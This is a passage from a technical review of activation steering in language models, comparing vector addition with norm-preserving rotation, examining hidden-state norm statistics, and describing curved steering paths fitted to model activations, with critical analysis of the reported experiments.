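The arc alone is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two curves. Suppose all tokens had the same norm and the same starting score. Adding a vector and rotating to the same final score would then give matrices that differ only in overall scale, so their effective rank would be the same. The gap must therefore come from how each method distributes its effect across tokens, or from the larger norm that addition leaves in the residual stream. A gated addition with α calculated for each token would help distinguish these explanations, but You and colleagues did not test one.

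### A comparison on human values

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared how well the two methods' steering vectors reflect relationships between human values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges values on a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. Abootorabi and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B toward each of 20 values and recorded the average shift each method caused in the hidden states. They then correlated the similarities between these shifts with those the circle predicts.

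In the base model, the correlation was 0.46 for addition and 0.40 for rotation, compared with 0.22 for the model's unsteered hidden states. In the instruction-tuned version, the correlations were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.13, respectively. With 190 pairs of values, the differences between addition and rotation are too small to establish that addition is better, but rotation did not preserve the structure of the values any better than addition did.

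Both methods start from a difference of means, so they should give similar results. Rotation may score slightly lower because it also shrinks the original hidden state, so the average shift includes a component unrelated to the value. Abootorabi and colleagues report that when steering toward one value, methods with a higher correlation more consistently strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

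### Rotation against a matched addition

The most direct comparison comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*. Their method, CAM-Steer, makes models respond more safely to harmful requests, including requests that involve several kinds of harm. It estimates the risk in each of seven categories, mixes seven safety directions accordingly, and rotates the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer. With z as the state scaled to length one, ρ as its norm, and d as the mixed direction, which has length one and is at right angles to z, the rotation is

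h′ = ρ · (cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

The angle θ rises with the estimated risk. To test whether the rotation itself matters, Wang and colleagues kept everything else and replaced it with three kinds of addition:

- Plain addition uses h + ρ sin θ · d.
- Rescaled addition does the same and then restores the original norm.
- Distance-matched addition uses h + 2ρ sin(θ/2) · d, which moves the state the same straight-line distance as the rotation.

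A judge model decided whether each response was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.4 | 72.4 | 94.4 |
| Plain addition | 87.4 | 83.6 | 95.9 |
| Rescaled addition | 88.0 | 85.9 | 96.6 |
| Distance-matched addition | 92.2 | 90.4 | 97.1 |
| Rotation | 93.8 | 92.7 | 97.5 |

Plain and rescaled addition give the state the same direction, so they differ only in its norm. Restoring the norm gained 0.6 points in Qwen, 2.3 in Llama and 0.8 in Gemma. With 1,400 requests, each percentage has a sampling error of roughly half a point to one point, so only the gain in Llama stands out. That gain is some evidence that keeping the norm helps, but it is much smaller than rotation's 9.2-point lead over plain addition in Llama.

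Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the lead to the spherical update itself, but their additions turn the state less than the rotation does. Adding a perpendicular vector of length ρ sin θ turns the state by arctan(sin θ), which never exceeds 45°. The turn is only 26.6° when θ is 30° or 150°, and the method allows θ to reach 150° in Qwen3-8B. Rescaled addition therefore follows the same arc as the rotation but stops earlier. Distance-matched addition can turn the state by up to 63°, and it came closer to the rotation's results in all three models.

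The angle may not explain everything. In Llama, where the largest allowed angles were between 22.5° and 45°, rescaled addition and distance-matched addition turn the state by angles within about 2° of each other, yet distance-matched addition scored 4.5 points higher. Keeping the norm can't explain the higher score, because rescaled addition keeps the norm and distance-matched addition changes it.

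Adapting the angle to each prompt also made responses safer. When Wang and colleagues rotated every risky prompt by the same angle, the rate of safe responses fell by 4.8 points in Qwen, 4.6 in Llama and 1.0 in Gemma. When they used a single risk detector and a single safety direction instead of seven, it fell by 5.8, 4.8 and 1.3 points. These losses are close to the differences between rotation and rescaled addition, which were 5.8, 6.9 and 0.9 points.

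For any θ below 90°, adding ρ tan θ · d would turn the state by the same angle as the rotation. Wang and colleagues did not include this control, so their experiment can't show whether rotation still has an advantage at equal angles.

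## Testing the case for a fixed norm

The case for steering along an arc depends on three assumptions: natural hidden states have nearly equal norms, their content lies in their direction, and changing the norm does harm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested all three in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They used four Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 9B, all released in 2024, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

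### Are the norms nearly equal?

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the coefficient of variation of the norm, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For Gaussian latent vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, it would be about 1.1%. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, it was typically 10% to 15%. It was lowest after the last layer, where steering can no longer influence any other layer.

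The spread also depends on which tokens one counts. The table gives the coefficient of variation three quarters of the way through each model's layers, averaged over ten text collections, including news, code, stories and scientific papers.

| Model | Last token of the prompt | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6% | 15% | 365% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 13% | 140% |
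| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 9% | 90% | 126% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 9% | 16% | 150% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 8% | 14% | 221% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 7% | 11% | 479% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 53% | 21% | 100% |

Gemma's norms varied far more than the other models' at most layers, and the spread depended heavily on the text. At the last prompt token, the spread was 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers. On generated tokens, the ones steering changes while a model writes, Gemma's spread was much closer to that of the other instruction-tuned models.

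Aparin and Gaintseva think Gemma's architecture is the cause. Llama and Qwen normalize only what a layer reads, while Gemma 2 also normalizes what a layer writes before adding it to the residual stream. Normalizing the outputs would by itself make their norms more alike rather than spread them out, but the learned weights that follow the normalization may undo this. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that training usually exempts these weights from weight decay, which keeps other weights small, so they can grow and add a lot of norm at once. The study includes only one Gemma model, so the architectural explanation remains a guess.

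The figures for all prompt tokens are very large mostly because of the first token. If one token in 200 has a norm 100 times that of the others, the coefficient of variation is 467% even when the other 199 norms are identical. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the first token's norm in DeepSeek-14B is several orders of magnitude larger than a normal token's. Two chat-template tokens reach similar norms from layer 22 on.

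In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in Llama models. A token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can draw only on itself. Its attention output is therefore a little longer than other tokens' and points in a more consistent direction. Feed-forward steps in the first two layers amplify this difference into a very long state that points the same way whatever the text is. Attention heads then use the first token as a sink, directing attention to it when other tokens hold nothing useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 94% of heads gave it more than 30% of their attention.

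Hidden states can reach such extremes because each layer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a coordinate of a hidden state can grow very large with little effect on what the next layer computes. Unlike an image generator's latent vectors, hidden states have no sampling rule that ties them to a common norm.

The assumption that norms are nearly equal is far from true across all tokens or all models, and it holds only loosely for generated tokens in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that their results do not support the idea that hidden states lie approximately on a sphere. This matters less for rotation methods than it may seem, because they keep each token at its own norm instead of forcing all tokens onto one sphere. They don't need equal norms if each token's own norm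 is the right one for it.

### Which sphere should an arc follow?

A narrow spread of norms would not prove that hidden states fill a sphere either. Hidden states lean toward a common direction, unlike Gaussian latent vectors, which point in all directions from the origin. Peng and colleagues describe the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B as "far from isotropic" for this reason. The mean hidden state at a layer is a long vector, and individual states are scattered around it. In GPT-2 XL, the mean states for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all promote the same words, such as "enormous" and "massive". They promote words such as "Elven", "cosmic" and "pounding" only after the overall mean is subtracted.

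When states share a large mean, their norms can be similar even if their deviations from the mean differ widely in size. Suppose the mean has norm 80 and each state's deviation is at right angles to it. Deviations of length 45, 60 and 75 then give states with norms of about 92, 100 and 110. The deviations vary by 25% around the middle value, but the norms vary by only about 10%. A cloud of points far from the origin can therefore have norms with a low coefficient of variation without resembling a thin shell.

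An arc therefore has two natural centers. One is the origin, because RMSNorm measures length from there, and rotation methods use a sphere with this center. The other is m, because the states are scattered around it.

Rotating the whole state about the origin removes some of what all states have in common, while rotating only the deviation about m keeps that shared part but removes more of what is specific to the prompt. Take the state with a deviation of 60 and a total norm of 100, and suppose that the steering vector is at right angles to both the mean and the deviation. Rotating about the origin to a concept score of 0.5 shrinks both parts by 13%, the mean from 80 to 69 and the deviation from 60 to 52. Rotating about m to the same score keeps the mean at 80 but shrinks the original deviation to 33. Both rotations keep the norm at exactly 100. Rotating about m also can't produce a concept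 score above 0.6, because only the deviation turns and its length is 60% of the norm.

Fixing the norm therefore does not determine which path to follow. Rotation about the origin gives the shortest arc to a given concept score on the origin-centered sphere, but that doesn't make the intermediate states more natural.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (You and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger assumption about where states lie. It derives its rotation method from a model in which desirable states cluster around the steering direction and undesirable ones around its exact opposite, with each cluster the spherical counterpart of a round Gaussian cloud. If that were true, most concept scores would be strongly positive or strongly negative. But states of both kinds share the same large mean, which subtraction removes from the steering vector, so their scores can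 be close together and near zero. The paper's suggested gate setting is consistent with this, since it makes the gate respond to score differences of a few hundredths. The method can still work, because it needs only a useful direction and a rule for how far to turn.

### Is the content in the direction?

The evidence for this assumption is much better. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes to recognize truthfulness, toxicity, and the sentiment of two sets of movie reviews. For each of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, they compared a probe trained on the raw hidden states with one trained on the states scaled to length one and one trained on the norm alone.

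Removing the norm never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and in about a third of the cases accuracy rose slightly. The norm alone gave accuracies between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives about 50%. For short movie reviews in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the raw states, 92.4% with the norm removed and 53.4% with the norm alone. The result also held in Gemma, so these concepts don't explain why Gemma's norms vary so much. However, the Gemma probes were weak overall, and for truthfulness even the raw states gave only 57.6%.

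A linear probe on the norm alone can only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept associated with intermediate norms. The choice of concepts also matters. For example, positive and negative reviews differ in content but probably require about the same amount of processing, so there is little reason to expect their norms to differ.

The case for a fixed norm may be weaker for reasoning. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (*The Tell-Tale Norm*, 2026) had models answer the same questions with and without a written chain of reasoning. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the hidden states had consistently larger norms when the model wrote out its reasoning. Tokens that direct an argument, such as "if" and "but", stood out in late layers.

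They also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They picked the features most active during reasoning and compared their strength with the norm. Across layers, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.88 in four models. This overstates the link, because both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the layers and would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The comparison at a fixed layer is better evidence.

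Their explanation is simple geometry. If a state is a sum of features at right angles to each other, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, then

‖h‖² ≈ z₁² + z₂² + …

Activating more features, or activating them more strongly, increases the state's norm. But the norm can't be used to tell which features are active, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call it a coarse, "energy-like" indicator. Both findings can be true because the direction identifies the content, while the norm roughly tracks how much of it there is. A probe for positive sentiment depends on which features are active, so the norm doesn't help it.

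The norm can also be informative to a researcher without being an input to the model. No layer uses the norm, so a state's length cannot signal to the next layer that the model is reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried to show that the norm matters causally by shrinking unusually long states to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. Accuracy on reasoning problems dropped sharply, much more than when they shrank the states of randomly chosen tokens. But shrinking a state makes everything that later layers add to that token ten times larger relative to it, without changing what the next layer computes from it. The experiment therefore shows that the balance between old and new content matters at those tokens. Some of the long states may also have been attention sinks, which occur in the middle of reasoning text as well as at the start.

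Zhang and colleagues used the norm in three ways to improve answers, and report an average relative gain of 4.5%. In one, they generated several answers and kept the one with the largest norm summed over its tokens. This sum favors long answers, so length might explain some of that method's gain.

Probing can also understate the norm's effect on behavior. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Accuracy was 81.6% from the direction and 29.7% from the norm, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They then moved the hidden states at eight middle layers by the same distance in two ways, either turning them or changing their length. With a move of 5 units, against typical norms of 15 to 25, turning the states raised the model's prediction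 loss more than five times as much as changing their length. But changing their length did more harm to subject-verb agreement, where accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1%, compared with 87.9% when the states were turned.

Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction encodes grammatical categories while the norm affects how the model uses them. Their result does not fully carry over to the models that most steering research uses. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes to the hidden state's norm raised the loss about five times as much as small rotations did. One possible cause is their formula for shortening a state. If the state is shorter than the distance moved, the formula multiplies it by a negative number and reverses its direction. Short hidden states in TinyLlama could therefore make changing the norm look far more harmful than it is.

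The assumption that an activation's direction carries its content therefore still stands for the concepts people usually steer. The norm may still affect what the model does next, and only an experiment that changes the norm at a fixed angle can settle whether it does.

### Six operations at equal concept score

Aparin and Gaintseva built such an experiment from six operations. All six move the state within the plane containing the state and the steering vector, so they differ only in how far they turn each token's state and what norm it has afterward.

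| Operation | Norm afterward | What all tokens have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | changes | the added vector |
| Rescaled addition | original | the added vector, before rescaling |
| Matched addition | changes | the final concept score |
| Rotation to a target | original | the final concept score |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | original | the angle turned |
| Rotation with a scaled norm | original times β | the final concept score |

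Matched addition calculates a separate strength α for each token so that every token ends at the same concept score. Each state then points in the same direction as it would after rotation to a target, so any difference in results between the two methods must come from the norm. Plain and rescaled addition also produce the same direction with different norms. Rotation with a scaled norm is the most direct test, because the experimenter can choose β freely without changing the direction.

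To make the operations comparable, Aparin and Gaintseva set target concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Matched addition and the two target-based rotations reached the target on every token. For the other three operations, they searched for the strength or angle at which the average score over many tokens equaled the target, though individual tokens still scored well above or below it.

They made each steering vector from 256 pairs of positive and negative examples and steered at 75% of each model's depth. To see whether steering worked, they scored multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA and measured the rate of positive or non-toxic continuations on the other datasets. To measure damage, they had the steered model answer 300 MMLU questions and computed its perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

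### Does changing the norm do the harm?

At low concept scores, matched addition and rotation to a target gave similar results. They should, because they are then almost the same operation. For a state that starts with a score near zero, matched addition multiplies the norm by

1 / √(1 − γ²)

where γ is the target score. This is 1.05 for a target of 0.3, 1.15 for 0.5 and 1.40 for 0.7.

The two operations differed at high scores, where keeping the norm was the worse choice. Rotation raised perplexity much more than matched addition did and caused a larger loss on MMLU, while the two steered about equally well on average. The effect on the steering task varied between models and datasets.

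The experiment with β shows the same pattern in more detail. The last two columns give the average improvement on the steering task in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76× | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8× | 8.0× | 6.2× | 6.7 | 7.3 |
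| 0.7 | 263× | 152× | 84× | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity of the four tested values in every model and dataset. Lowering the norm by 10% made perplexity much worse. Results on the steering task varied by at most 2.5 points across all tested values of β. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, strong rotation raised perplexity more than in the average model, but a larger norm again reduced it, from 453 to 282 times the normal level.

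These results contradict the assumption that a change in norm causes the harm. Reducing the state's norm is harmful, as it was for image generators, but increasing it moderately helps when the state has rotated far from its original direction. A method that keeps the original norm loses this benefit.

The choice of norm matters less in practice than the factor of 1.8 suggests. At a score of 0.7, a model whose normal perplexity is 10 would still have a perplexity of about 840 with the longer norm, and could barely predict ordinary text. Performance on the steering task was also worse at 0.7 than at 0.5. Most of the available gain was already present at 0.3, where perplexity rose by about 70% and the norm made almost no difference. Tuning the norm would therefore help little at a sensible steering strength. If the norm makes a large difference, the steering is probably too strong.

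Among the fixed-strength operations, rescaled addition performed much like plain addition at every target, although rescaling removes all the extra norm. Aparin and Gaintseva write in their summary that rescaling worsens text quality, but in the paper they report that the two methods stay close. Neither account suggests that restoring the norm helps. In the CAM-Steer experiment on harmful requests, restoring the norm after addition brought only a small gain.

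Rotation by a fixed angle also kept the norm, but at high targets it raised perplexity far more than rescaled addition did. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how each operation distributes its effect across tokens. Two methods with the same average concept score can rotate individual tokens' activations by very different amounts.

The first token may account for much of the difference, although nobody has tested this. Adding a vector of norm 50 turns a perpendicular state of norm 100 by 27°, but a state of norm 10,000, such as an attention sink's, by only 0.3°. Plain and rescaled addition therefore barely turn a sink, while all the other operations turn it as far as any other token. If steering covered the first token of each Wikipedia passage, these other operations would have disabled a sink that most attention heads rely on. That would explain why rotation by a fixed angle did so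 badly, and possibly also why the norm mattered so much for the operations with a fixed target but hardly at all for addition. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered would be an easy check.

The study has several other limitations. It covers only three kinds of concept and one way of making steering vectors. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth, and the best norm could be different earlier in the model. They measured stability mostly by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is weak evidence of whether the steered model's own writing is coherent or repetitive. They also tested no β above 1.2, so the most helpful norm at high scores is unknown.

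### Why a longer state might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects how much a hidden state can represent at once. If the norm is fixed, strengthening one concept weakens everything else in the state. For example, rotating a state of norm 100 to a score of 0.7 shrinks the remainder, which carries the prompt, to a norm of 71. A β of 1.2 raises it to 86.

However, β enlarges the concept and the remainder equally, and normalization then removes the increase, so this kind of extra capacity can't help the next layer process the prompt.

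Alternatively, a longer state may dampen what later layers add, an effect that Figliolia and Millidge also describe in unsteered models. According to a formula from Peng and colleagues, a small change δ at right angles to a state x moves the normalized state by about δ / RMS(x).

For the experiment with β, dampening is more than a possible side effect. It follows exactly from the architecture. Let F be what a later step adds to the stream, which depends only on normalized states. If every token's state is β times as long, the update becomes

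βh + F(Norm(βh)) = β · [h + F(Norm(h)) / β]

The expression in brackets is the ordinary update with the step's output divided by β. The β in front doesn't change the direction, so the next normalization removes it. The same argument applies to every later step, up to the final one that produces the token scores. Raising all norms by 20% therefore gives the same output as leaving the norms alone and multiplying everything the later layers add by 0.83. The extra normalization in Gemma doesn't change this, because Gemma's layers also take only normalized states as input.

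If tokens start with scores near zero, matched addition at a score of 0.7 is likewise equivalent to rotation with the later layers' outputs reduced to about 0.71 of their size. The shrinking experiment on reasoning did the opposite, in effect enlarging those outputs.

So the norm helps by weakening later layers, but it is unclear why a strongly steered model does better when they are weaker. These layers may respond badly to states unlike any in training and produce outputs that do damage. Another possibility, closer to the idea of capacity, is that the outputs are harmless in themselves but drown out a remainder that rotation has already shrunk.

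Weakening later layers by raising the norm does not always help. At a concept score of 0.1, where the steered states are still nearly normal, raising the norm made perplexity slightly worse. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that, in training, rescaling a model's initial hidden states from a norm of about 2 to about 45 raised its perplexity by 0.4. Figliolia and Millidge also consider weak late layers a waste of computation, and found that models trained better when each layer's influence did not depend on the norm.

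The existing data are slight evidence against the capacity idea, at least if it means restoring the remainder to its original length. At a score of 0.5, restoring that length would take a β of about 1.15, so perplexity should be about the same at β = 1.1 and β = 1.2. Instead, it fell from 6.9 to 6.2 times its normal value, which suggests that the best β is higher than 1.15. Testing values up to 2 or 3 would show where the benefit ends.

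A better experiment would replace the later layers' outputs. Vardhan and Teja did something similar when they inserted attention outputs from an undisturbed run into a disturbed one, which undid 28% of the damage from turning the states. For steering, one would record everything the later layers add in an unsteered run, insert it into a run steered to a score of 0.7, and vary β. If a longer state helps because the later layers' outputs are faulty, the benefit should vanish once those outputs come from the unsteered run, and a larger β might do harm by weakening useful outputs. If a longer state helps because it protects the shrunken remainder from any later outputs, a larger β should still lower perplexity.

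## Curved paths fitted to a model's own activations

An arc around the origin passes through the same directions as a straight line. A path that leaves the plane containing the arc and the line gives the next layer inputs that no value of α would produce. Several research groups have built such paths by fitting them to the hidden states a model produces naturally. They often call these paths geodesics, meaning shortest paths, but which path is shortest depends on how distance is measured.

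### Three ways to measure distance

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compare three choices. Each is a metric G, which sets the cost of a small step from any hidden state in any direction. If π(t) is a path, with t running from 0 to 1 and π′(t) as its rate of change, its length is

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √( π′(t)ᵀ · G(π(t)) · π′(t) ) dt

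A geodesic is the path with the smallest length between two given states.

The flat metric is the identity matrix, G = I. Under this metric, a step of a given size has the same length at every point and in every direction, so the geodesic is a straight line. Ordinary steering uses this metric.

The density metric makes steps cheap where natural hidden states are common and expensive where they are rare:

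G(h) = I / (a · e^(−E(h)) + b)

The energy E(h) is low for common states, so e^(−E(h)) works as a density, and a and b are positive constants. In an invented example, the states for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The density is 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, with a = 1 and b = 0.01. Each unit of distance then has a weighted length of about 1 on the circle and 10 off it. The straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long and has a weighted length of about 19.5. The path around the circle is 2.69 long but has a weighted length of only about 2.7, so the geodesic follows the circle.

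The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the model's output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ · g · J(h) + εI

Here J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the hidden state, and g measures distance between outputs. The small term εI gives some length to steps that leave the output unchanged. Many steps do, because a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, while the probabilities of seven days and "anything else" can vary in only seven independent ways. The idea comes from research on image generators. According to *Prompt Geometry* (2026), geodesics under a pullback metric follow the data in VAEs and GANs, but straight lines between latent vectors do not.

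### The days of the week, step by step

The clearest example uses questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" With seven starting days and additions of one to seven, there are 49 prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues built and tested the path as follows:

1. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on every prompt and recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 28 of 32. They also recorded the probability of each day and of all other tokens together.
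2. They reduced the states to the 64 directions in which they varied most, using principal component analysis (PCA).
3. They averaged the states of all prompts with the same answer, which gave seven centroids, one for each day. The centroids lie roughly on a circle, in the order of the week.
4. They drew a smooth closed curve, called a cubic spline, through the seven centroids. This curve is their estimate of the activation manifold.
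5. For each pair of days, they took 50 states along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the two centroids. They put each state into the model in place of the last token's own state, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts.

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moves the probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumps between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes become more probable than any single day. Readers can compare the two paths with a slider in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work.

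Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, and each day's score depends on how far the state lies toward that day. A state at Tuesday scores 1.00 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies only 22% of a radius from the center. There, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20, Monday and Thursday score 0.05, and the other days score slightly below zero. The state barely favors any day, so tokens unrelated to weekdays can overtake them.

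Slerp around the origin would also cut across the circle of weekdays, because the circle is centered on the average hidden state for the task rather than the origin. Slerp follows the same directions as the straight line and only restores the norm, which cannot bring back the lost information about the day.

### What the measurements support

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. For letters and ages, the curve is open instead of closed. They also fitted a second curve, the behavior manifold, to the model's natural outputs, and used both curves to make two comparisons.

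They first asked whether distances between hidden states match distances between outputs, without any steering. The distance between outputs was the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. They then steered and measured how far the outputs strayed from natural ones. For an output p and the nearest natural output q, the deviation is

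−log Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ)

which is zero when p and q are the same. Adding this up over the 50 states gives the path's energy.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, line | Energy, curve | Energy, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

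On average, the line had 2.8 times the energy of the curve. For weekdays, the average deviation on the line is equivalent to about 4% of the probability leaking to unrelated tokens, compared with about 1% on the curve. The weekday average understates the worst cases because it includes pairs of neighboring days, where the line and the curve nearly coincide. For ages, the figures are 42% and 19%, so even the fitted curve gives fairly unnatural outputs.

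Steering along the curve changed only the 64 PCA directions and kept the rest of the prompt's state, while steering along the line replaced the whole state. This difference could have made the line look worse, but it can't explain the results for weekdays and letters, where the line had 2.7 and 2.9 times the energy of the curve. These tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, which can differ from each other in at most 48 directions, so the 64 PCA directions include every difference between them. For ages, with 909 prompts, replacing the whole state may account for part of the gap.

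A more serious limit is that the curve passes exactly through every centroid. When steering reaches Tuesday, it inserts the average state from prompts whose answer is Tuesday, so the model unsurprisingly answers "Tuesday". A path of straight segments between neighboring days would pass through the same centroids. If the centroids were evenly spaced on a circle, this path would stay at least 90% of the radius from the center. Comparing the spline with it would show whether the curve between centroids matters or only the centroids themselves.

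The circle is part of a curved cylinder, where each position represents both a day and how sure the model is of it. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B additions of up to 20 days, which make it less certain of the answer. When they grouped the centroids by the size of the addition, they found a stack of circles that formed this cylinder. Steering around the circles for additions up to 15 still moved through the days in order, but the model was less certain on each successive circle.

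### From outputs back to hidden states

Wurgaft and colleagues used the pullback metric to test the opposite direction, from outputs to hidden states. They chose 20 outputs along the behavior manifold between two answers, then searched for hidden states that would make the model produce them. Starting with the straight line, they adjusted the path until the outputs matched. They compared the adjusted path with the activation manifold using R², which is 1 when a path lies exactly on the manifold.

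For weekdays, the recovered path had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. The search did not use the curve through the hidden states, so its result is independent evidence that this curve matters for behavior, although the match is weak for ages.

Many different hidden states can produce the same next-token probabilities, so matching the outputs was not always enough to find the curve. When fitting the curves for months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also penalized unusual norms, to keep the search from reaching the right outputs through states with large norms.

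The result also depends on the choice of target outputs. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length one, so all possible outputs lie on a sphere, and the shortest path between two of them along the sphere is an arc. Halfway along the arc from "certainly Monday" to "certainly Thursday", Monday and Thursday each have a probability of 50%, and Tuesday and Wednesday have a probability of zero. The shortest path therefore skips the days in between, much as straight-line steering does. The path through Tuesday and Wednesday is the shortest only if every output along the way must be one that the model produces naturally.

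*FishBack* (2026) uses a pullback metric, G, without fitting a curve. A small step δ changes the output by about ½ · δᵀGδ in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If w is the direction that raises the concept fastest, the step that achieves a given gain with the least change in the output is proportional to G⁻¹w. This step favors directions that promote the concept while affecting little else. The method recalculates w and G after each step, so the path can bend.

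*FishBack* reports that its method changes the rest of the output less than every other steering method it tested, for the same change in the concept. It tested GPT-2 Small and models with about 8 billion parameters, where it had to approximate the metric. *Prompt Geometry* cites a study of GPT-2 in which the correction was large. The pullback metric differed from the flat one by more than 97% on one measure and effectively used only a few percent of the available dimensions. Steering with the pullback metric needs no labeled intermediate points, but it only protects the next token's probabilities, which may be a poor guide to the effect on a whole answer.

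### A grid of words and a toy car

A model could have learned the order of days and months from its training text. To test an order it couldn't have learned there, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. Each prompt was a 2,048-word random walk over the grid. After reading enough of the walk, Llama predicted words from neighboring squares, and its hidden states formed a curved sheet that matched the grid.

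Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a cylinder with 81 words, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Steering along the sheet could move the model's predictions up or down the grid within a column, or sideways within a row. Straight-line steering made the predictions jump from the starting square to the final one.

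The other test used a small network that predicts the next video frame in a simulation of a car trying to climb out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve to the network's internal states, ordered by the car's position. States along this curve produced frames of the car moving smoothly up the hill. States along the straight line between the curve's ends produced frames where the car was blurred or ambiguous, then suddenly appeared at the end. This closely resembles the poor pictures from the middle of a straight line between two noise vectors, but here the cause is that the line leaves the curve representing position, regardless of the norm of the states along it.

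The numbers from this test are weaker evidence than the pictures. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated these outputs, which were probabilities over positions, from how close an internal state lay to points on the same curve, so some agreement was built in.

When the target was the plain shortest path between two outputs, the search found internal states that left the curve. It followed the curve only when the researchers penalized unnatural outputs. The recovered path was then on average 0.29 units from the curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

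### Curveball Steering

Fitting these curves requires knowing the order of the answers. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) try to find a curved path from only two sets of examples, one with a behavior and one without it.

Raval and colleagues began by measuring how curved the space of hidden states is. They trained several VAEs to compress hidden states into low-dimensional latent vectors and used a pullback metric to find the shortest path between two latent vectors. They divided the length of this path by the straight-line distance and repeated this for 500 random pairs per concept. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts such as corrigibility and power-seeking. They take this as evidence that the space is not flat.

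The ratio does not isolate curvature, because the path's length is in units of the hidden state and the straight-line distance is in units of the VAE's latent vector. A decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space. The metric also lengthens paths where the VAEs disagree, which can happen because data are scarce. Comparing each path with the straight line between the same two hidden states would isolate curvature better.

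The steering method uses polynomial kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. The kernel version does the same after adding products of entries, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, to the original entries. A straight line in this larger feature space can correspond to a curve among the hidden states. For each generated token, the method

1. maps the hidden state into a small number of these features,
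2. moves the result a distance α in feature space, in the direction from the mean of the examples without the behavior to the mean of those with it,
3. maps the result back to a hidden state, using an approximation because no exact inverse exists, and
4. adds back the part of the original state that the features could not represent.

The last step keeps much of the information about the prompt, which replacing the state with a centroid would lose.

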